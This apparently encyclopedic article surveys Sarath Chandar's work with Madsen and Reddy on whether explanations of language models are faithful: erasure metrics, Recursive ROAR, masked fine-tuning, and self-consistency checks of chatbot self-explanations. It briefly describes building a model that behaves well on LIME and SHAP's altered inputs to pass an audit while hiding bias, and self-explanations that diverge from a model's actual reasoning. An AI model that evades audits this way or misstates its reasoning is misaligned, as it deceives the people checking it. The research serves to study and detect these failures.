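# Sarath Chandar on the faithfulness of AI explanations and the case for new interpretability paradigms

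## Sarath Chandar's research and the problem of faithful explanations

Sarath Chandar is a machine-learning researcher, an associate professor at Polytechnique Montréal and a core member of Mila, the Quebec artificial-intelligence institute. Most of his work is on lifelong learning, which aims to build models that keep learning after deployment. Since 2020 he has also worked on interpretability, the effort to explain AI models in terms people can understand. His main collaborators in this work are Andreas Madsen, who was his doctoral student until 2024, and Siva Reddy, a professor at McGill University. An explanation of an AI model can be clear and convincing but still wrong about the model. In their papers, mostly on models that process text, they study how to detect such errors.

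### Career and lifelong learning

Chandar earned a research master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras with Balaraman Ravindran, then a doctorate at the Université de Montréal with Yoshua Bengio and Hugo Larochelle. He leads the Chandar Research Lab and has two research chairs: a Canada Research Chair, whose subject is lifelong machine learning, and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. He says his long-term aim is to develop interactive learning algorithms that keep learning from experience. Mila's profile *Sarath Chandar* also lists interpretability and AI alignment among his topics.

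An ordinary model learns once, from a fixed body of data. In *Empowering machines with lifelong learning*, a profile for the research organisation CIFAR, Davidson (2020) quotes Chandar as saying that some systems go out of date so fast that their owners retrain them every few weeks, which takes a great deal of computing, time and data. Training the old model on the new data alone would use fewer resources, but it tends to destroy the model's earlier skills because the updates overwrite the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) on which those skills depended. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In the talk abstract *Towards lifelong learning systems*, Chandar describes it as a core challenge alongside capacity saturation, the point at which a network has no room left for new tasks.

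One example of the kind of remedy the Chandar Research Lab looks for is a method that adapts the learning rate as new tasks arrive. Training moves a network's weights in small steps, with the gradient giving the direction of each step and the learning rate its size. The lab's method adds up the gradients separately for each task and uses these sums, which record where each task has pushed the weights, to adjust the learning rate. In the lab's experiments, this reduced forgetting and let learning on one task help with another. The method also beat several leading methods on complex datasets, and it can be added to existing methods.

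Chandar founded the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAs), which first met at McGill in August 2022. In their announcement, *1st Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAs)*, Precup, Chandar and Pascanu aimed to bring together several research communities, including continual learning and transfer learning, that all wanted to move beyond the standard assumption that data comes from one fixed distribution.

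Madsen brought interpretability to the lab as a student. In the thesis *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen (2024) recalls that neither Chandar nor Reddy knew much about the field at the start. Madsen's interest began in the summer of 2015 with work on a prototype search engine for recruiters, and with the worry that a biased recruiter could pick candidates by prejudice even if the model were perfect. Chandar has given an invited talk on rethinking interpretability, but the detailed arguments are in joint papers with Madsen as first author, so the views described here belong to all the authors. Work on the subject has continued since Madsen left the lab. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI*, the page of a Montréal research group on AI safety, lists Chandar on a project to improve the faithfulness of self-explanations, which are a language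 model's explanations of its own output.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Madsen's thesis cites documented failures of hiring software, including a system that favoured "Chess club member" on a résumé and disfavoured "Women's Chess Club member". An employer who wants to know why such a system marked an applicant down might use an importance measure, a common type of explanation that scores or ranks the input words by how much they mattered to a prediction. If the measure is accurate, "Women's" will appear near the top. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this case to show how an explanation can alert an employer to a possible bias even if the employer hasn't collected anyone's gender.

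Now suppose the explanation gives the applicant's degree as the reason instead. Employers often turn people down over their degrees, so a recruiter would probably accept this. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but it is not faithful, because the degree had little to do with the model's output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

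An explanation can also be faithful but sound implausible. Madsen and colleagues describe software that rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. They also describe a hospital that needed people to type patient data into a computer but accepted only candidates with programming experience. A faithful explanation of either rejection would sound like a mistake. It would also be very useful, because a bias metric can only test for attributes that somebody thought to list, and floor-buffing is unlikely to be one of them.

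### Why nobody can label the true explanation

To test a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, researchers have people label the reviews and then count how often the model agrees. They cannot test explanations this way, because each label would have to be a true account of how the model got from a review to its score. The calculation inside a large neural network is too complex for any annotator to follow, even with access to all the weights. Annotators can say which words would have swayed *them*, so comparing an explanation with their answer tests only whether it is plausible. The model may have used quite different words.

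Researchers therefore fall back on proxies, testing for some measurable property that a faithful explanation should have. One such test, which Madsen, Reddy and Chandar went on to develop, is to hide the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the model does worse than when random words are hidden. Madsen (2024), in the defence slides *New faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, reproduces a joint paper in which the three say that earlier proxies involve some mix of incorrect assumptions, heavy computation and the use of a stand-in for the model that people want to explain.

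Madsen describes two layers of false confidence that a bad proxy can create. A poorly designed test leads people to trust a false explanation, which then leads them to trust the model. By this reasoning, a persuasive but false explanation is worse than none. Without an explanation, an employer knows that the screening software is a black box and may audit it or decline to use it. If the employer is wrongly told that the degree was the problem, they have less reason to investigate, and the software goes on marking women down.

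The argument holds only if nobody checks the explanation, though. In drug discovery, scientists use importance measures to pick out stretches of a genetic sequence that may be responsible for producing a protein. Madsen and colleagues accept this use because the explanation serves as a hypothesis, which a physical experiment then tests. A false explanation wastes an experiment. Hiring has no equivalent routine experiment.

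### The survey of post-hoc methods

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys the methods then available for explaining neural networks used in natural language processing (NLP). It was published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2022. The title refers to a distinction between post-hoc and intrinsic explanations that runs through all the group's work. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was built without regard to being explained. An intrinsic explanation comes from the structure of a model designed to be interpretable. The textbook example is a decision tree, where the series of questions that leads to the answer is itself the explanation.

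Chandar and his co-authors saw practical reasons to prefer post-hoc methods. Investigators can apply them after a model has caused harm, they suit industries such as banking that already audit finished models, and they cannot make the model perform worse. Critics, however, doubted that anyone should expect a model to be explainable if it was not designed to be. Intrinsic methods were also open to doubt. The survey quotes Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". A neural module network, for instance, answers a question by running a readable chain of steps, such as "find", then "filter", then "find the largest number", but how it produces that chain may be as obscure as anything in an ordinary network. In 2021 Chandar and his co-authors still thought post-hoc methods could have the greater impact if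 they could be made accurate. By 2024 they were arguing that neither approach had succeeded and that the field needed new ones.

The survey sorts methods first by what they communicate, and orders these kinds roughly from the concrete to the abstract.

| What it explains | Kind of explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Input features | Which words mattered most? |
| One prediction | Adversarial examples | What change to the input would break the prediction? |
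| One prediction | Influential examples | Which training examples shaped the prediction? |
| One prediction | Counterfactuals | What would the model accept as an opposite example? |
| One prediction | Natural language | What would an explanation in sentences be? |
| One output class | Concepts | Which concepts, such as a film genre, account for the class? |
| The whole model | Vocabulary | How does the model relate words to each other? |
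| The whole model | Ensemble | Which examples are representative of the model? |
| The whole model | Linguistic information | What linguistic information does the model use? |
| The whole model | Rules | Which general rules summarise some part of its behaviour? |

A second way to order the methods is by how much information they need. The least demanding only require running the model and looking at its outputs. Others need the training data, the gradients or the table of numbers that represents each word, and some need every weight and operation. Intrinsic methods are more demanding still, because they work only for one architecture.

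Importance measures belong to the first row of the table. Such a measure takes an input of *d* words and a class to explain, and returns *d* numbers, one per word. The abstract kinds of explanation further down are usually easier to understand, but the authors warn that they may reflect the model less well, and they regard this trade-off as unavoidable. People want an explanation to pick out one or two causes from many, and an explanation that leaves out most causes cannot match the model perfectly. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and it makes sense to compare explanations that are about equally selective.

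### What the survey found about measurement

Some kinds of explanation are easier to check for faithfulness than others. Checking an adversarial example is close to trivial, because one only has to confirm that the model's prediction changed and that the new text still means the same as the old. For importance measures, researchers had tried several strategies, but Madsen and colleagues found little agreement on how to measure faithfulness, or even on what it should require.

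Some researchers tested a method on a model simple enough to read. LIME makes altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the network's responses. Its inventors ran it on a logistic regression and compared its scores with the regression's own weights. That is a fair check, but a method can recover the weights of a simple model and still fail on a neural network. The survey also reports a more alarming weakness in LIME and a related method, SHAP. Because both depend on altered inputs, somebody can build a model that behaves ethically on the altered copies but not on the real inputs. An employer who wanted to hide a bias against the women's chess club could, in principle, pass an inspection this way.

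Other researchers wrote down axioms, properties that any good importance measure should satisfy, and built a method to satisfy them. The best-known product is integrated gradients. The plain gradient method scores a word by how much the output changes when the input changes very slightly, and it can miss things. Take a model with a single input *x*, whose output equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 a tiny change does nothing, so the gradient is zero and the input looks irrelevant, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if *x* went to 0. Integrated gradients instead starts from an uninformative baseline *b*, averages the gradient along the straight line from *b* to *x*, and multiplies by the distance:

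score = (*x* − *b*) × average gradient between *b* and *x*

With *b* = 0 and *x* = 2, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. This property is called completeness, and it means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline.

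The argument is elegant, but it did not settle whether integrated gradients is faithful. Later tests on language models found that its faithfulness depends at least on the task. One possible cause of unfaithful scores is the multiplication by (*x* − *b*), which has no direct relation to the model. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but not that the total is divided correctly among the words.

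Comparing two explanation methods with each other is weaker evidence still, since both can be wrong in the same way. SHAP's inventors had people assign importance by hand and correlated the results with SHAP's scores. This is valuable, but the survey rightly treats it as a test of usefulness to humans, separate from faithfulness. The remaining strategy was to compare an explanation with a random one, which is a low bar but at least tests the explanation on the model itself.

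For importance measures, the authors advised continuing to work on measurement and putting more of the effort into establishing the fundamental requirements for a faithful explanation.

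## Measuring whether word-importance explanations are faithful

The most widely used test of importance measures is the erasure metric, which Wojciech Samek and colleagues proposed in 2017. It masks the words that an explanation ranks highest, replacing them with a placeholder. If the explanation is faithful, this should lower the model's accuracy more than masking the same number of random words. The comparison is necessary because masking enough of any text will lower accuracy.

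### Why a drop in accuracy proves little

Suppose a model that classifies film reviews gets a review wrong when the word "great" is masked. The word may have determined the original classification. But the model may also never have been trained on text with missing words. The masked review would then be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the error would be weak evidence that the word mattered. Comparing the result with random masking doesn't remove this problem, because masking carefully chosen words may produce text even less like the training data than masking random ones.

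In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) show that an ordinary model can handle masked text badly. They masked every word of the test texts given to RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. This left only the length of each text as information, so a model that handled masks properly would do about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After the usual fine-tuning (further training on one task), RoBERTa did worse than that. Models of this type usually train with only 12% or 15% of the words hidden, while the erasure metric hides up to 100%. Fine-tuning on complete texts probably also makes them lose the ability to handle masks, which is the catastrophic forgetting that Chandar's work on lifelong learning tries to prevent.

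### Repairing the test by retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix for image models in 2019. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), masks the 10% of each input ranked most important, trains a new model on the masked data and measures its accuracy, then repeats the process at 20%, 30% and so on. Each new model is therefore tested on the same kind of masked inputs it was trained on.

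ROAR can misjudge a faithful explanation when the text contains redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", either "great" or "liked" is enough to show that the review is positive. If a model relies only on "great", a faithful explanation will rank "liked" low. But once "great" is removed, the retrained model can use "liked" to do just as well, so the faithful explanation looks no better than a random one.

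Madsen, Nicholas Meade, Vaibhav Adlakha and Siva Reddy (2022) fix this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, which Chandar did not co-author. Their method, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the importance scores after each round of masking and retraining, so "liked" ranks highest in the second round and is masked next. They checked the method on an artificial problem with 16 input features, of which four carry the same information and twelve carry none. The ideal order removes the four informative features first. Recursive ROAR exactly matched the result of that order, and ROAR fell short of it.

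### Relative area between curves

Each test produces two curves of accuracy against the share of words masked, one for the explanation and one for random masking. Madsen and colleagues introduced the relative area between curves (RACU) to turn them into a single score. RACU divides the area between the two curves by the area that a perfect explanation would achieve, in which accuracy falls immediately to its level at 100% masking.

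Let *x*ᵢ be the share of words masked at step *i*. Let *g*ᵢ be the random curve's accuracy minus the explanation's accuracy at that step, and *h*ᵢ the random curve's accuracy minus its own final value at 100% masking. Then:

RACU = Σ ½(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ)(*g*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ₊₁) ÷ Σ ½(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ)(*h*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ₊₁)

Here is an example with invented accuracies and only three steps:

| Words masked | Random | Explanation | *g* | *h* |
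|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The top sum is ½ × 0.5 × (0 + 0.15) + ½ × 0.5 × (0.15 + 0) = 0.075. The bottom sum is ½ × 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.25) + ½ × 0.5 × (0.25 + 0) = 0.225. RACU is 0.075 ÷ 0.225, or about 33%. A score of zero means the explanation did no better than random words, and a negative score means it did worse.

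### Faithfulness depends on the model and the task

The Recursive ROAR study covered eight datasets and two types of model, RoBERTa and an LSTM, which is an older kind of network that processes text word by word. It tested four importance measures. Three use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The study tested the fourth, attention, only on the LSTM, which uses attention weights to combine the words.

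No measure was best across all models and tasks. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9% with the LSTM. With RoBERTa, it scored −27.9% on bAbI-3, a set of synthetic stories with questions about where people and things are. With the LSTM, attention was the best measure on SNLI, and integrated gradients was the best on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend any measure in general, and that anyone using one has to test it on their own model and task. The results also weaken the theoretical case for integrated gradients, which needed about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was often less faithful.

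But retraining creates its own problems. Madsen says it takes ten retrainings for every combination of explanation, model and dataset. The method also leaks the correct labels. An importance measure explains the correct answer, so the method may mask "bad" in negative reviews while leaving it in positive ones. A model trained on the masked reviews can learn that "bad" means a positive review, and its accuracy may then rise as more words are masked. The authors argue that leakage can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but it still makes a low score hard to interpret.

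For anyone with a deployed system, the worst problem is that the test measures a model other than the one in use. An employer who wanted to know whether an explanation of its screening software was true would instead learn about ten newly trained models.

### Training one model to handle masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar removed the need for retraining by changing how the model is first trained. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model, meaning one whose explanations can be tested for faithfulness directly, with little computation. Peter Hase and colleagues had already trained models to handle a fixed number of masked words. Their own method, masked fine-tuning, lets the number vary.

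Masked fine-tuning leaves half the texts in each small training batch whole, which preserves the model's normal performance. For each of the other texts, it picks a random rate between 0% and 100% and masks roughly that share of the words, chosen at random. Training on these texts teaches the model to predict as well as it can from the remaining words. The validation data, used to choose the best version of the model, contains a whole copy and a masked copy of each text.

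Training the model on randomly masked texts doesn't guarantee that it can handle texts masked according to an explanation. Madsen and colleagues therefore check with a statistical test called MaSF, which they adapted from computer vision. They run the model on randomly masked validation texts and record its internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute, to establish what is normal. They then mask test texts according to an explanation, calculate how unusual the new activations are, and combine the results into one p-value. A p-value below 5% counts as a sign that the masked texts are out-of-distribution.

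If the texts pass, the researchers plot the masking curve. They compute the importance scores, mask the top 10% of words and measure the model's performance. They then recompute the scores on the masked text and mask another 10%, repeating until every word is masked. This is Recursive ROAR without the retraining, so they can test the same model that will be deployed. With the importance scores already computed, measuring faithfulness on all 16 datasets in the study took 38 minutes on one graphics processor for the smaller of two RoBERTa models.

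### What the new test found

Masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, averaged over the 16 datasets. Training only on masked texts did reduce it, so leaving half of each batch unmasked matters. The average slightly overstates the method's performance because it leaves out training runs that failed to converge. On two of the synthetic story datasets, up to three of five runs with the larger RoBERTa were unstable. The paper attributes this to settings that had not been tuned for such data, and it includes the failures in the results for each dataset. Masked fine-tuning also needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data.

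The study tested nine importance measures, some of which are variants of the same method. Two methods work by masking. Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records how far the model's score for the correct answer falls. It doesn't account for words that become important only after another word is masked. Beam search, which Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah proposed for this purpose, looks for the best order in which to mask all the words. At each step it tries masking each remaining word in turn, keeps the ten most damaging sequences so far and extends those.

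Most measures also come in a signed or an absolute version. A signed measure separates words that support the correct answer from words that count against it, while an absolute measure records only how strongly a word matters. These are the RACU scores on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, with the smaller RoBERTa:

| Method | Absolute | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4% | not applicable |
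| Input times gradient | 23.5% | −12.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3% | 105.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 54.9% | 171.3% |
| Beam search | not applicable | 187.3% |

RACU scores can exceed 100% because RACU defines a perfect explanation as one that lowers accuracy as much as removing all the information at once, and a signed measure can lower it further. In the positive review "The plot is silly but the acting is superb", a signed measure can have "superb" masked first and leave "silly" in place, so that the model gives the wrong answer. Accuracy then drops below the level of a blind guess. If the explanation in the worked example had brought accuracy down to 0.10 at 50% masking, its RACU would have been 144%.

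A score of 187.3% therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is more than perfectly faithful, and a signed score can't be compared directly with an absolute one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair and also report the area without the division.

Signed input-times-gradient did worse than random masking on SST2 and on about half of the other datasets. The paper calls this curious, since integrated gradients also multiplies a gradient by the input and did much better. It suggests that integrated gradients might improve without the multiplication.

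Madsen presents the results as showing that faithfulness no longer depends on the model and task, because some measures now do well on every dataset. Signed leave-one-out scores above 100% on all 16, so it is a reasonable default for practitioners. But a given measure's scores still vary widely, with absolute integrated gradients ranging from 25.4% on a paraphrase task to 100.9% on bAbI-3. Both models in the study are also RoBERTas, so we can't tell from it whether the large differences between RoBERTa and the LSTM would disappear too.

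### How much the scores can show

The procedure depends on the masked texts being in-distribution, which, as the paper acknowledges, no statistical test can prove. A low p-value is evidence of a problem, but a high one may only mean that the test missed it. On a few datasets, the test also rejected completely masked texts as out-of-distribution after masked fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to a shortage of such texts in the validation data and notes that the model's accuracy on them was fine. This explanation is plausible, but accepting it means trusting a cruder check over the test.

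The claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful has weaker support. On SST2, the plain gradient scored 26.1% under Recursive ROAR and 40.4% under the new test, and on bAbI-2, absolute integrated gradients rose from 42.0% to 98.3%. Madsen suggests that fine-tuning with missing words makes the model rely on more relevant signals. However, the comparison changes both the model and the test, and the new test has no label leakage to lower the scores. A proper ablation would apply the new test to a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The authors did not run one because the masks would be out-of-distribution for that model, making the scores invalid.

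Beam search raises a different difficulty because it optimises the same metric used to evaluate it. A high score shows that the search worked, but adds no independent evidence that the ranking describes how the model reached its answer. In its signed form, the search looks for the quickest way to make the model fail, much like an adversarial attack. Madsen and colleagues see the optimisation as a benefit because, if the metric is sound, the ranking that maximises it is the explanation people should want. Whether they are right depends on how well the erasure metric measures faithfulness, which a better search can't establish.

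Beam search doesn't always score highest. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, signed leave-one-out scored 323.1% and beam search 261.4%, since a search that keeps only ten candidates can miss the best order. Beam search is also slow. It took almost 21 hours on bAbI-2, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out, and could not be run on the four datasets with the longest texts.

Someone has to choose masked fine-tuning before deployment, so the method can't help an investigator who later examines a finished hiring system.

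### Later work and text generators

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach for existing models. They fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then mask only a random part of what the explanation ranks highest, never masking more than they did in fine-tuning. The same copy works for every explanation, and the random masks don't leak labels. But the test is again run on a copy instead of the model that people want to explain.

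Their method for testing metrics is useful in itself. They took a good explanation, added increasing amounts of random noise, and checked whether each metric ranked the results correctly. In one image test, ROAR ranked them almost exactly backwards, while F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. On SST2 with an LSTM, though, even the plain erasure metric ranked them perfectly. Out-of-distribution inputs may therefore do less harm in some text tasks than the theory suggests, at least when a metric only has to distinguish an explanation from noisier versions of itself, which is easier than comparing different explanation methods.

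Masked fine-tuning was designed for models like RoBERTa, which already have a mask token and are mostly used for classification. Chatbots and other text generators usually learn by predicting the next word and have no mask token. The 2024 paper left these models to future work but suggested hiding random words in the input while training the model to generate text as usual.

Researchers still apply erasure tests to text generators. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks the model's attention to the top-ranked words, up to 20% of the input, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked words with whitespace. Ordinary training includes neither change, so the original objection to the erasure metric applies to both tests.

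The most direct extension is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs that Madsen co-wrote without Chandar. It credits the earlier work with bringing masks into fine-tuning and moves the idea to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a text generator with eight billion parameters that learns by restoring masked words at every rate of masking, so a mask comes to mean "no information here". The paper makes this a formal condition called validity, which requires that a test change the input only in ways that the training has prepared the model for.

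Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients to explain its output, starting from the mask instead of the usual row of zeros. Strictly, the model was trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to word, not on the blends between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as states it was trained on. They also report that interpretability improves as models grow, but they base this on four metrics of the model's internal concepts, so the finding doesn't extend to the faithfulness of word-importance scores.

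## Testing the explanations that language models give of themselves

Chatbots explain their own answers, often without being asked. These self-explanations are harder to test than importance measures because many companies let outsiders only send text to a model and read its reply, so researchers can't retrain the model or look at its activations. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed a self-consistency check that needs only the model's replies. They use the explanation to change the input, then ask the model again in a new session to see whether its answer changes as the explanation implies it should.

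### How the check works

In the paper's main example, a user gives Llama2 a résumé and asks whether the candidate is a good fit for a senior software engineering job. The model answers no. The user then asks for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes, and the model changes "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". In a new session, the user submits the edited résumé with the original question. The model answers yes, so the explanation passes the test. The new session matters because the model might answer yes only to comply if the earlier request were still in its context.

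The edited résumé is a counterfactual explanation. The study also tested feature attribution, in which the model lists the words it needed, and redaction, in which it masks those words itself.

| Explanation | What the model writes | What happens next | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | An edited text | The model classifies the edited text | The answer the user asked for |
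| Feature attribution | A list of important words | Researchers mask those words, and the model classifies the result | "Unknown" |
| Redaction | A copy of the text with the important words masked | The model classifies the masked copy | "Unknown" |

The last two follow the logic of the erasure metric, but a chatbot's reply doesn't include the probabilities that earlier versions of the metric used. In 2023, Shiyuan Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for numerical confidence scores, but the scores were unreliable, and ChatGPT tended not to call a text positive or negative when information was missing. Madsen and colleagues made use of this tendency by letting the model answer "unknown". Without this option, the model would have to guess when all the relevant words were removed, and a lucky guess would wrongly suggest that the words didn't matter.

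Masking again raises the problem of out-of-distribution inputs. The authors warn the model in the prompt that the text may contain redacted words, and they found that this barely affected accuracy on complete texts. They also argue that a redaction must be in-distribution because the model wrote it. Since redaction and feature attribution gave similar results, they conclude that masking is harmless in feature attribution too. This argument is weaker than the statistical test they used for RoBERTa, because a model can write a strange text when told to and still handle it badly in a new session.

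### The 2024 experiment

The study covered five chat models: Llama2 (70 billion and 7 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion and 7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They date from 2023 and newer models have long since replaced them, so the results describe that generation. The authors left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI kept updating them, which would have made the results impossible to reproduce. They also feared that the licence could make them liable for damages if they published unflattering results.

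The tests used four tasks. In IMDB, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In bAbI-1 and MCTest, it answers multiple-choice questions about short stories, which in bAbI-1 are synthetic and very simple. In RTE, it decides whether one statement follows from a passage. With Llama2-70B, the researchers also varied the prompts, for example by asking how "you" or "a human" would classify the text.

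They kept only the cases that a model had classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that had wrongly classified a positive review as negative could be asked to make it negative, return it unchanged, and pass. But dropping the misclassified cases means that each model is scored on a different set of texts, which makes the models harder to compare.

The results varied by model, task and type of explanation:

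| Explanation | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Llama2 and Mistral on IMDB | Llama2 and Mistral were not consistently faithful on other tasks; Falcon did badly on all four |
| Feature attribution | Llama2-70B on RTE and bAbI-1; Mistral on IMDB, far ahead of the other models | Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B |
| Redaction | Llama2-70B on RTE and bAbI-1; Falcon-40B on IMDB and MCTest | Falcon-40B on bAbI-1, where the smaller Falcon beat it |

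Even on the film reviews alone, the most faithful type of explanation was counterfactuals for Llama2, feature attribution for Mistral and redaction for Falcon-40B. Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations, except for Falcon. The authors concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general and have no reason to trust free-form ones that this kind of check can't test.

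Changing the prompt made little difference, which the authors welcomed as a sign of robustness. But they had also suggested that asking about "you" might matter if the model could draw on knowledge of itself, and that wording made little difference either. In their examples, the model classified the text, explained and reclassified in three separate sessions, so it wrote each explanation without seeing the answer it was supposed to explain. Perhaps the models were mostly using general knowledge about what makes a review positive.

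### What a failed check shows

A failure doesn't prove that a model can't explain itself. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt, or another attempt with the same prompt, might have produced a faithful explanation. But they argue that ordinary users won't try six prompts and compare the results, so even one natural prompt that produces unfaithful explanations is a serious problem. This is a good argument against the public relying on self-explanations, but it provides little evidence about what the models could do with better prompts or training.

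The authors also can't rule out that the model misunderstood the instructions, but they cite high scores on at least one dataset as evidence that the prompts were clear enough. They add that misunderstanding a natural request for an explanation would still be a limitation that matters to users.

The check used for feature attribution and redaction, unlike the erasure metric, has no comparison with random words. A model that answered "unknown" whenever the text contained a mask would pass every time, and one that tended to guess would fail even if it had listed the right words. None of the models behaved like the first on every task, but some of the differences between them may reflect how readily they guess. Masking random words would help to separate this tendency from the faithfulness of the explanations.

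### What a passed check shows

A counterfactual that passes shows that the edit changes the model's answer, but not that the biology degree was *the* reason for the rejection. The model might also have said yes if someone had deleted "Women's" from "Women's Chess Club member". An employer who saw only the edit to the degree would learn something true about the model but miss the bias.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise the broader objection that tests comparing a model's outputs measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could reach its answer in one way and produce its explanation in another, perhaps using different weights, and the two could still agree. They were writing about earlier tests, but the argument applies here too. When they ran several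 tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests often gave different results.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. They present it as only a small step closer to the model's workings and still call it a measure of consistency. CC-SHAP also depends on SHAP's scores being faithful, which can't be assumed.

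Madsen and colleagues mention the objection in one sentence and don't answer it. Elsewhere they write that a model that imitated people well enough, at both classifying and writing counterfactuals, would give explanations that are "self-consistent and thus faithful". Parcalabescu and Frank reject that inference. If faithfulness means reflecting the process behind an answer, successful imitation isn't enough. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study of models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, gives some reason for concern. It found that self-explanations largely matched human judgement but that a gap remained between the models' apparent and actual reasoning.

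The objection mainly affects what we can infer when a model does well. It weakens the paper's main conclusion less, because the warning against trusting self-explanations is based on cases where models failed.

Some explanations also pass the test while explaining very little. One film review complained that a movie about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly was awful, seemed to be set in America and gave Kelly an Irish accent. Researchers asked Llama2-70B to make the review positive with as few edits as possible. It instead wrote an entirely new review, which praised the "wild west atmosphere" and called the film a must-see. In the next session the model classified this text as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, though it showed only that the model can recognise a very positive review.

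Word lists can be too broad in the same way. One RTE passage was about Microsoft raising Hotmail's storage limit to 250MB, following Google, Yahoo and Lycos. When asked for feature attribution, Llama2-70B listed "Microsoft" and "storage capacity" among eight important items. When asked for a redaction, it left both in place and masked only Hotmail, 250MB and the three rivals. Both explanations passed, so we can't tell from the check whether "Microsoft" was important. The authors accept that a model could pass by redacting the whole text, which would be useless to a reader, but they say they didn't see this happen.

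### Training models to explain themselves better

Madsen and colleagues suggested training a model on one type of explanation and testing whether other types improve. Improvement would suggest a general ability to explain, perhaps including free-form explanations that nobody can check directly. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka tried this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), using two sizes of Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama2.

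True explanations weren't available to train on, so the researchers built approximate ones. They used leave-one-out to find the word that most supported the model's own answer, which in "I hate waking up early" might be "hate". The attribution explanation is that word, the redaction masks it, and the counterfactual replaces it with a word like "love". They trained the model on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 from its original training to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

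Their version of the check is stricter about length. In the main tests, an explanation could list, mask or change only one word, which rules out wholesale rewriting. It passed if the model's answer changed. These are the shares that passed for the 13-billion-parameter model on Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative:

| Explanation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
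| Attribution | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Redaction | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 | 0.595 |

The one-word limit partly explains the low scores. Even the specially constructed attribution explanations passed only 30% of the time in a sample of this model's training data, because many tweets contain several words that point to the same answer.

Training the model to classify correctly, without explanations, gave no comparable benefit. But explanation training didn't help everywhere:

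| Model | Explanation and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Attribution, AGNews (news topics) | 0.248 | 0.199 |
| 13B | Redaction, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| 13B | Counterfactual, SNLI | 0.243 | 0.192 |
| 7B | Counterfactual, Sentiment140 with no word limit | 0.246 | 0.231 |

All these scores come from training and testing on the same type of explanation. The authors' suggestion concerned transfer between types, where Doi and colleagues also found improvements. A model trained only to name important words in tweets also became better at redactions and counterfactuals. Transfer to new tasks was less reliable. Training on attribution for tweets raised attribution scores by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews, but models trained on the other two types struggled with unfamiliar tasks.

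This supports the suggestion only in part. All three types depend on finding the most influential word, so a model that learns this skill should improve at all of them. The words the model picked did change with the task, from emotional words in tweets to names such as "Iraq" and "Google" in news, which is evidence against a fixed trick. But this doesn't show that the model would give a more faithful answer to an open question such as "Why did you reject this applicant?"

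### Written reasoning as an explanation

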